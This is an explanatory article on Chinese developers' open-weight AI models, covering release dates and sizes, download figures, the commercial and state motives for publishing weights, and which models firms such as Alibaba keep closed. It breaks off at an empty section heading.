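# Chinese open-weight AI models and the safety commitments of their developers

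## What is an open-weight model, and which Chinese companies release them?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run on their own machines and change. Most of the leading Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release their strongest models this way, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. Many of the Chinese developers have also made voluntary safety pledges. Seventeen companies signed the first set, the AI Safety Commitments, in December 2024. A pledge binds the company that signs it, but after an open release other people decide how the model runs.

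### Weights, training and access

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model can predict text and eventually write it. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. The program that runs them is short by comparison and mostly standard, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware effectively has the model.

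Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. A manufacturer can use it to teach a general model about its production line. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, because that tendency is stored in the weights, which further training can change.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on private servers, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Chinese developers commonly sell access through an API and also publish the weights, partly for commercial reasons.

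Chinese companies and state media usually call these open-weight releases "open source", but many people would reserve that term for releases that also include the training data and training code, which few developers provide. The state-run People's Daily acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source", for AI models, mainly refers to open weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe openness as a gradient. At one end are models that nobody outside the developer can use, and open-weight releases are far from that end.

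Releasing a model's weights without its training data limits which safety claims outsiders can check. Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, says it excluded material on exploiting software flaws and breaking into systems from the training data for its Hy4 model. People who download Hy4 can test its hacking skill thoroughly, but they cannot confirm what it was trained on without seeing the data.

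### Why a release cannot be undone

Tencent posted Hy4's weights on GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode on 20 November 2026, according to ITHome's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Each download is a complete copy that runs without a key from Tencent or a connection to its servers. Hy4's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone with a copy to post it elsewhere. If Tencent deleted all four pages, new users would have to find the files somewhere else, but copies already downloaded would not be affected.

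The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. MWS Cloud, a Russian company, sells customers access to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and processes their requests on its own infrastructure in Russia, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). DeepSeek ordinarily doesn't see those requests, and it has no account to close if a customer uses the model for fraud. Use is even harder to observe from outside when a company runs a model only for its own staff. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, on Revolut's own servers.

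A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to repair every copy. When DeepSeek revised V4.1 Flash on 17 October 2026, the new version went live on its website, app and developer platform, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. MWS Cloud chose to install the October revision, but another host could keep running the September version, with any faults DeepSeek had since corrected.

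Copies of a model become harder to trace once people modify them. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but its configuration files showed that it was derived from DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A private user who fine-tunes a model without telling anyone leaves much less evidence than a large public company with a conspicuous product. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so a search for files identical to the original would miss the modified version.

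None of this applies to a model that people can reach only through its developer. For example, DeepSeek (2026) gave its API customers four days' notice that, from 14 September, it would send every request for the older V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and charge V4.1-Flash prices. Anyone running a downloaded copy of V4-Pro could keep using it.

Governments can also cut off access to closed models. About a month before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, two closed models from the American developer Anthropic, over security concerns, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, a Reuters report carried by Prothom Alo. Anthropic's customers had no copies of the models to keep running. A similar order against Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights could have shut down Moonshot's own service while leaving downloaded copies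 running.

Having a model's files is not enough to run it, because the largest models need far more memory than a home computer has. A model with 2.8 trillion weights fills about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. DeepSeek (2026), in the Chinese version of its September announcement, invites organisations that want to deploy V4.1 Flash on a large scale to get in touch if they have about 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster. Those able to run the largest models are mostly companies, universities, governments and customers of companies that rent out hardware. Smaller versions need less hardware. Tencent released a flash version of Hy4 with about 220 billion parameters, and Alibaba announced plans to release the weights of a Qwen model with 27 billion, which a single well-equipped desktop computer can run in compressed form.

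### The companies and their releases

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. Some are young companies that do little besides AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Others are large technology groups for which models are one product among many. The young companies have less computing power, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have tended to concentrate on one flagship model at a time. Alibaba, which has a big cloud business, maintains a family of Qwen models in different sizes.

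The main releases since the beginning of 2025 run as follows.

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffers the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history.
- June 2025: Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, publishes the weights of Ernie 4.5.
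- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, as The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports.
- By mid-2026: DeepSeek publishes a preview of V4 together with its weights. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters.
- June 2026: Z.ai opens GLM-5.2, and its share price jumps, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.
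- July 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3 on 16 July (17 July in some press accounts) and publishes the weights on 27 July. At 2.8 trillion parameters it is the largest open-weight model to that date.
- August 2026: On 13 August Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it has done so for a model in its top "Max" tier, and DeepSeek launches the finished V4 Pro, as Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, reports. Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 in the same week.
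- September 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash on 10 September.
- November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro early in the month, and Tencent those of Hy4 on 20 November.

Several of these models launched days before their weights were released. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and Alibaba waited about ten days with Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November, promised the weights "in the coming days", and published them 16 days after launch. Until the weights are released, the model is in effect closed, and the developer can watch how customers use it, correct it, or decide not to publish the weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of V4.1-Flash on the day it launched the model.

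The interval between launch and weight release can also be longer. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026 and said it would publish the weights after completing safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Z.ai set no date. The table therefore lists GLM-5.3 for Z.ai.

Most of these models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token (a word or part of a word), so two numbers describe their size. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters roughly determines how much computing each token takes. The sizes come from company announcements and press reports on them, including Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* for Qwen, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1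 Pro* for Kimi and ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) for GLM. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* compares Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6-Pro with DeepSeek's October revision but gives no size.

| Company | Main business | Latest open flagship | Weights published | Parameters, total (active) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
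| DeepSeek | AI research, chat app, API | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion (8 billion for input, 16 billion for output) | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Qwen3.8-Max | 13 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Global Times, Lv |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi assistant, API | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Metro Libre |
| Z.ai | AI models, coding subscriptions | GLM-5.3 | After its mid-August 2026 launch | 753 billion | ChinaTechNews, Xataka |
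| MiniMax | AI models for text and media | H3 (video generator) | Early August 2026 | – | Global Times |
| Tencent | WeChat, games, cloud computing | Hy4 | 20 November 2026 | 770 billion (49 billion) | ITHome |
| Xiaomi | Phones, home electronics, cars | MiMo V2.6-Pro | By October 2026 | – | Tom's Hardware |

DeepSeek calls V4.1-Flash the smallest model of a new family, and a V4.1-Pro is to follow. The table includes Flash because DeepSeek reports that it outperforms the much larger V4-Pro, which the company is retiring from its service. MiniMax's H3 produces video with sound, so it is not comparable with the language models in the table. MiniMax also builds language models, and Reuters reported in July that it was developing one with 2.7 trillion parameters.

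### How widely others use them

The most quoted figure is 10 billion downloads worldwide. An official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave it at a press conference on 20 July 2026, according to China Daily's *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). He did not explain how the ministry had counted. People's Daily was still using the same figure in late November, so it can't be used to measure growth since the summer.

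The ministry's count is also hard to reconcile with public figures. Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers look for open models, publishes download statistics, and a chart that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce shows that each of the big model families, including Qwen, had under 400 million cumulative downloads in October 2025. The ministry must have counted much more than those families on that one platform. It may have included Chinese platforms, image and speech models, and many small variants, but that is a guess.

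Shares of downloads are more informative, though they also vary by source. Meinhardt and colleagues cite figures showing that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. According to Lv, Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share at 41%, and Chinese models had overtaken American ones for the first time. In the earlier figures, they were already ahead by August 2025. The two counts probably differ in method as well as period, so the difference between 17% and 41% is not a reliable measure of one year's growth.

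The evidence on derivative models, which are made by modifying published weights, is older but points firmly the same way. The ATOM Project, which tracks open models, found from Hugging Face data that 63% of the new derivatives uploaded in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. In March 2026 Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on the platform than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Some derivatives are national projects. For example, a version of Singapore's Sea-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is built on Qwen.

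The most recent figures, reported by People's Daily, are for traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. It handled 119.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, and Chinese models had by then led its rankings for 29 weeks in a row. The token count covers Chinese models in general and includes only traffic from customers who buy through OpenRouter. That week's traffic was less than a quarter of the 500 trillion tokens that the same article gives for a single day's use in China.

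Nobody has a complete count of how many people use open-weight models, and nobody can make one. A single download can serve thousands of customers, as at MWS Cloud, while an automated test system may download the same file repeatedly without serving any users. Copies running on private servers send no usage data to anyone, including the developer.

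## Why do Chinese companies release their best models openly?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets competitors sell a model that was expensive to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around 200 million, presumably US dollars. Chinese developers still have several reasons to publish, and these differ between a start-up such as Moonshot and a cloud company such as Alibaba.

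Two industry insiders have explained the choice at length. Li Zixuan, who directs product and AI strategy at Z.ai (Zhipu), spoke on the record in November 2025 for ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke privately to investors for four hours, and a Chinese transcript of the meeting leaked in July 2026.

The transcript is unofficial. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording behind it. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translates a longer version and flags a line about "not open-sourcing" that contradicts Liang's other remarks and is probably a transcription error. But ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was furious about the leak and paused a new funding round, which suggests that the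 transcript is broadly genuine.

### Scarce computing power

US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. If a developer publishes a model's weights, hosts and customers supply the chips for running it, and the developer can keep its own for training the next one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, counts this among the reasons why start-ups release their models openly. Serving a popular model can take far more chips than training it, because training uses a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while serving takes more with every new customer. Kotasthane and colleagues, who set out this argument for open release in order to reject it, say that a mass-market service can need ten to a hundred times as many chips as the training did.

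There is plenty of evidence for the shortage itself. Liang told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took more than 30 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both were among the largest models of 2025.

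The gap in spending is less certain. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in capital investments in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. A footnote gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. Depending on which Chinese figure is right, the American companies spent roughly four to nine times as much. Luong's list of Chinese providers omits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which may explain some of the difference between the two estimates for China.

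None of this proves that scarcity causes open release. In Wu's translation, Liang complains that too little computing power means fewer experiments, so researchers learn more slowly, which is a separate problem from serving customers. Kotasthane and colleagues call the scarcity explanation a myth. They argue that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity, and point out that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company, has been the most prolific publisher of weights, while poorer start-ups often tried to sell access first. Meta also released open models, though it faced no export controls.

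These objections are weaker than they look. Alibaba published many Qwen models, but until August 2026 it sold its top-tier models only as a service. ByteDance keeps its main models closed and, according to Li, dominates the Chinese API market. So the companies with the most chips have held back their best models more often than the start-ups have, as the scarcity explanation predicts.

The evidence of spare capacity is doubtful as well. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were running at only 20–30% of capacity, but idle machines in remote regions may be too old or too poorly connected to serve a frontier model. Kotasthane and colleagues themselves mention pressure on cloud providers to raise prices, which would be surprising in a glut. Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that Zhipu has considered a custom chip as demand for its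 models soars.

A shortage of chips probably means that a start-up loses fewer sales by releasing its model openly, because it could not have served some of those customers anyway. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the company could instead keep the weights private and raise its prices or limit the number of customers.

### Customers who avoid a Chinese API

Li told ChinaTalk that in the United States, "people just don't accept your API." American customers want their data to stay in the country. If the weights are open, they can use GLM through Fireworks or Groq, two American inference hosts, or install it on their own chips. One of the interviewers, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, said he could not sign up for a Chinese company's API at work, although he uses several Chinese models when he trains his own.

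Li says some Chinese enterprises also will not send data to any other company, including Z.ai and Alibaba, so contractors install DeepSeek's models on the enterprises' own machines. Releasing models openly therefore brings in users in China as well as abroad.

Li's testimony makes this one of the best-supported motives, since he runs the API that American customers refuse to use. But it is hard for a developer to charge customers who will never use its API. When Fireworks runs GLM, the customers pay Fireworks. Moonshot and Alibaba have begun to ask outside hosts for a share of revenue, which suggests that they wanted more than popularity with other companies' customers.

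Releasing models openly also has not ended distrust of the services that Chinese companies host themselves. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of worldwide visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. By some counts, Chinese models were already ahead in downloads by then.

### Fame, recruits and investors

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li says DeepSeek's R1 changed the company's mind by showing that a developer could become famous through an open release and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he told ChinaTalk.

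Zhipu wanted to be known in America partly to help it sell in China. Li says Chinese technology media follow what prominent people in Silicon Valley say about models, and Chinese enterprises pay attention to a developer's reputation abroad. A favourable post from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can therefore help Zhipu sell to a customer in Beijing. Li says the company would never have been able to join the Silicon Valley discussion without open models.

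Liang puts more weight on his staff. In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, he called open source a cultural behaviour more than a commercial one and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. According to Wu's translation, he told investors in 2026 that keeping the team together was practically the company's "only core interest". According to a line of the transcript quoted in kuber.studio's *DeepSeek's Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together.

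Companies can also retain staff with money. Liang said that the risk of losing people had fallen substantially after DeepSeek's recent fundraising, because employees received large numbers of share options. Fame becomes harder to win as more companies publish strong models. Months after GLM-4.5 had made Zhipu much better known, Li still saw people on Reddit asking what GLM was. Zhipu had 20,000 followers on X, while Lambert thought that DeepSeek had about a million.

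Popular open models may also attract investors. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Luong treats the listing as a sign that widely downloaded open models help young companies raise capital. That may be right, but investors were eager for AI companies in general, and the listing does not show how MiniMax would have done with closed models. In May 2026, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside fundraising, according to The Low Down, and Liang put up 40% of it himself.

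### Cloud sales

Alibaba can make money from a model it gives away because developers who build on Qwen need servers, which Alibaba rents out. Kotasthane and colleagues quote its chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open source would increase demand for AI and therefore for training and inference. In 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google, which own everything from the cloud infrastructure to the applications.

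Alibaba's results are at least consistent with this. Its cloud revenue was 34% higher in the September quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute the growth in significant part to developers who build on free Qwen models. The totals are not enough to establish this, because Alibaba also sells closed models through the same cloud, and developers who download Qwen can run it on servers rented from Amazon instead.

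ByteDance's success with closed models is also evidence that a cloud company does not have to publish weights to attract customers. Cloud sales explain how Alibaba can afford to release a model like Qwen3.8-Max, but they do less to explain why it would want to, since it could keep the model closed and both sell access to it and rent out the servers.

### What a start-up earns

A start-up without a cloud business has to persuade people to pay for its service when they could run the same model elsewhere. Li told ChinaTalk that customers often ask how Z.ai's version differs from the one they can install themselves. The company tries to offer faster output, web search and connections to other software. It also sells programmers a flat-fee subscription, so they don't have to count tokens. Li thinks subscribers are more likely to stay. He would be happy with a small share of the market, and says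 it would be huge if 5% of Anthropic's Claude users switched to GLM.

DeepSeek depends on the same kind of sale. Under its MIT licence, it earns nothing from companies that run its models on private machines. ChinaTalk therefore infers that the business customers Liang called DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue must be paying for the API. In The Low Down's translation, Liang talked of earning a few hundred million US dollars from businesses in 2026 and said DeepSeek would not be far from a net profit if demand were higher. He thought API sales alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. He did not expect high margins, because too many Chinese companies were building similar models.

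This was a founder talking to investors about money he hoped to earn. ChinaTalk also cites an older DeepSeek analysis, from February 2025, that needs similar care. It put R1's income at $562,027 on an average day, with a profit margin of 545%. DeepSeek calculated that income as if it had charged the full R1 price for every token, but much of the traffic was free or discounted, so the company received less.

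Zhipu's revenue grew as much as fourfold in the first half of 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Liu and Osawa in an interview for *Chinese AI Developer Zhipu’s First Half Revenue Grew Fourfold*. But Zhipu did not release GLM-4.5, the open model that made the company known abroad, until that July. GLM-4.5, which Li uses to illustrate the benefits of openness, therefore contributed little to that growth.

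On this evidence, a start-up can publish its best model and still increase its sales, but nobody has shown that it earns more than it would by keeping the model closed. In The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang claims only that open-source development and making money are not mutually exclusive.

### Pressure on American prices

When several hosts offer the same open model, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it. That limits what anyone can charge for a closed model of similar quality. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the same index of benchmarks. Kotasthane and colleagues see this as a competitive strategy, because a Chinese company could make OpenAI's product less profitable without having a better one. Lower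 profits would leave the American companies with less to spend on their next models.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, made a similar point in March 2024, when his models were still closed. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him as saying that it would probably be irrational to open-source a leading model, and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". In August 2025, after Moonshot had published Kimi K2, an interviewer asked him whether openness was a technical belief or a market manoeuvre. He acknowledged that it was a mixture.

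Open models may well hold American prices down, but that is a poor reason for any one company to give its model away. Low prices hurt Chinese developers too. Hosts can undercut Moonshot with Moonshot's own model, and Liang told investors that prices in China were already low enough for a price war. American developers still have considerable pricing power, as Kotasthane and colleagues concede, and many enterprises still pay extra for the latest American models. A start-up that publishes its weights also pays for the whole release, while all of OpenAI's competitors share any benefit from weakening OpenAI.

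### Support for Chinese chips

Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's software, CUDA. Rival chipmakers have to offer software that runs important models well. Cheung and Wang point out that if a developer publishes its weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to the model directly. Liang told investors that Nvidia's software advantage was crumbling quickly, but also that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

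Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk. Liang said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. He added that the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" ones.

However, Huawei could have tuned its chips to DeepSeek's models without a public release if DeepSeek had given it the weights. Publishing them lets smaller chipmakers do the same without negotiating for access. The chip industry gains first, and model developers benefit later if they can buy better chips at home, which is little help to a start-up that needs revenue this year.

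### State strategy or company choice

Some of these benefits matter more to China than to the company that publishes the model, so the Chinese state has its own reasons to favour openness. Luong explains the national advantage with two feedback loops.

In the digital loop, companies publish models, other developers adapt them, and the improvements help with the next models. For example, ByteDance's small video-captioning model, which was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. In the physical loop, cheap open models spread through factories, warehouses and robots. Their use produces data that nobody could collect from the web, and those data improve the models, which makes them worth using more widely. A factory can adapt a small model without the most advanced chips, so Luong argues that US export controls, which target the training of large models,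 do little to interrupt the physical loop.

Luong is less convincing on how the gains get back to the company that released the model. Yang said that open weights do not help Moonshot improve its base model, though they can help it find customers. A factory that runs Qwen on its own servers does not need to send its data to Alibaba. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection reduced equipment repairs by 20%, which is a gain for the factory. Luong also acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and quotes a complaint by Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, that high-quality data in China are "fragmented and scattered". The two loops could still strengthen Chinese industry over many years, but they are a much weaker explanation for why Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026.

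Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations instead of a single mechanism:

1. Chinese companies spend much less on training, so they give away less. They use efficient designs, build on one another's releases and, according to American accusations, train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones.
2. Open models bring China prestige and influence.
3. Free models damage the business of American developers.
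4. China can absorb the cost. State-dominated banks and public funds supply cheap capital, too many companies enter the market, and a price war follows.
5. Free models create demand for things that China sells, including cloud services and energy equipment.

The five explanations are not entirely consistent, as Kotasthane and colleagues point out. Low training costs would make a release cheap, whereas the cheap-capital explanation allows that a release may be expensive. The prestige explanation assumes a deliberate geopolitical strategy, while overinvestment and a price war could happen without one. The authors reconcile these last two explanations by suggesting that Beijing saw that a movement it had not started was useful, and then encouraged it. They find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough.

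Luong gives the state a larger role, describing Chinese open AI as state-directed. State support includes electricity bills up to 50% lower for data centres in some regions, subsidies for using models, and millions in local government investment in open-source AI. But Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has merely adapted to a shortage of chips. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a firmer view to Luong, that the strategy is "a coherent doctrine". Cheung and Wang also regard Beijing's support as calculated, but add that companies would have their own reasons to publish weights even without a government push.

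The companies' record fits the Takshashila account better. Beijing has promoted open AI platforms since 2017, yet Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until his company changed course in 2025, and ByteDance's main models are still closed. If the state were directing companies to publish their best models, it probably would not have let some of the largest companies refuse. Cheap electricity and capital make a release easier to afford, but companies with closed models can benefit from them too.

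Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, given the Communist Party's power over any company of DeepSeek's size. But Beijing's power to prevent a release doesn't mean it ordered the earlier ones.

### When the motives weaken

Companies with more computing power lose more by releasing their models openly. A start-up that cannot serve all its potential customers loses little when someone else hosts its model, but a company with enough chips to serve them loses sales. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API in 2026. Alibaba had the infrastructure to serve customers and other cloud products to sell them.

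A developer with many paying customers also has less need for publicity and can lose more when another host undercuts its prices. American companies would still distrust Chinese APIs and refuse to send them data, even if the developer had won customers in China. The developer might respond by keeping its newest model for its own service and publishing an older or smaller one. It could also license the newest model's weights privately to a few American hosts.

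The reason Yang gave in 2024 for releasing models openly applies to companies that are behind, so it would no longer apply to one that took the lead. His own company, Moonshot, published the weights of Kimi K3 even though the model beat every rival in blind testing by developers on a leaderboard for web interfaces, as Cheung and Wang report. This is only a partial test, because first place on one leaderboard is not a general lead. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, so no Chinese company has yet had to decide whether to release the weights of the world's strongest model.

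Competition can lead a company to keep releasing its weights even when it has chips and customers. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max 17 days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. It is harder to charge for a closed model when a strong rival is free, though the timing doesn't prove that Alibaba was responding to Moonshot. According to The Low Down, Liang expects only three or four serious developers to remain in China. Having fewer rivals would reduce this pressure.

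Kotasthane and colleagues also expect consolidation before any retreat from openness. They add that foreign customers must first depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they will not leave, and that other countries' open models must be good enough that further Chinese releases have little effect on American prices. They expect the state to impose limits from around late 2028. A cloud company deciding for itself would have much the same reasons to wait, although Alibaba has already shown that it may close a model sooner.

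DeepSeek would probably be among the last to stop releasing its best models openly. Liang believes openness helps his researchers' morale, a benefit that more chips or customers would not replace, and he told investors that the company would likely keep its most advanced models open. Safety does not seem to have been a factor. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of more general AI never came up in the four-hour meeting. A start-up short of chips and customers has the same commercial reasons to publish a model whether the model is dangerous or harmless.

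## Which models do the same companies keep closed?

Chinese companies decide model by model whether to publish weights. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In November it launched Qwen4-Max, a newer model of the same size, without publishing the weights. Most of its rivals have also published the weights of some models and withheld others, though few have switched between the two as often.

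### Who keeps what

ByteDance is the most consistently closed of the big Chinese developers. Customers can use its main models, called Doubao, only through ByteDance's own apps and API. The company publishes some smaller models, including the video-captioning model that led Hugging Face's downloads in late 2025. But it keeps its flagship image and video generators closed, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. MiniMax, by contrast, published the weights of its video generator, H3, in August 2026.

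Baidu and Zhipu (Z.ai) went from closed to open in 2025, Baidu with Ernie 4.5 in June and Zhipu with GLM-4.5 in July. Neither has released the weights of all its models since. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Baidu releases the weights of "some" of its flagship models. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026) reported that Zhipu was again holding back some of its newest models by early April 2026. Zhipu then opened GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 over the summer.

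DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their flagships most reliably. DeepSeek posted both sizes of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to the Italian site AI-Radar, and Moonshot has released a series of large models since Kimi K2. But technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's writer in May 2026 that the research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. This is one visitor's account of what one group of employees said, but it is plausible because outside hosts take customers from Moonshot's own API.

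### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba calls its top tier of Qwen models Max. It started the Max line in January 2025 and did not publish the weights of any Max model until August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The following sequence comes from the Qwen team's dated list of recent open releases on GitHub and from reports on the closed models.

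- September 2025: Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its first model with a trillion parameters. People can use it in Qwen Chat or through Alibaba Cloud's API, but they cannot download it, as The Decoder reports.
- February and March 2026: Alibaba opens the Qwen3.5 series, in sizes from 397 billion parameters down to 0.8 billion.
- About 1 April 2026: Alibaba launches three closed models. They include Qwen3.6-Plus, which is meant for coding, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, sound, images and video. Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday, points out that the previous Omni model was open.
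- 16 to 22 April 2026: Alibaba opens two small Qwen3.6 models, with 35 billion and 27 billion parameters. Between the two releases it launches Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as a hosted service only, according to The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* (2026).
- 20 May 2026: Alibaba announces Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit and keeps the weights closed. The GitHub list contains no Qwen3.7 model of any size.
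- 3 August 2026: Alibaba starts selling access to Qwen3.8-Max and promises the weights for the following week, as Quartz (2026) reports.
- 12 August 2026: Alibaba publishes the weights under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. This is the date on its own list, while Lv and other journalists give 13 August. A version with 27 billion parameters follows on 14 August.
- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without weights, after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

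Alibaba usually keeps its Max models closed. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, and Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model it has opened. Qwen4-Max was a return to this practice, but some accounts misleadingly treat the closing of Alibaba's top model as new. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an issue of Graham Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, says that Alibaba kept its top model proprietary "for the first time" shortly before April 2026. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. The confusion is understandable, because the largest Qwen3.5 model on Alibaba's list was open in February. The new development in spring 2026 was that Alibaba also closed a lower tier, the Omni models.

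Even Qwen3.8-Max is only partly open. According to the Qwen team's Hugging Face page, the free model reads only text and must reason before every answer. The paid version also reads images, can answer immediately and has built-in tools. It takes in a million tokens by default, while the free model handles about 262,000 unless the user extends it. Qwen3.8-Max came second on Vision Arena, a leaderboard for models that interpret images, using an ability that the download lacks. Alibaba can therefore sell features that other hosts don't get by installing the files.

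Qwen4-Max has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. Alibaba says it will "soon" release smaller open-weight models from the same series. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that the company gave no names, sizes, licence or date at the launch. Smaller models can still be strong. Qwen3.8-27B ranked third among open-weight models soon after its release, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

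### Departures from the Qwen team

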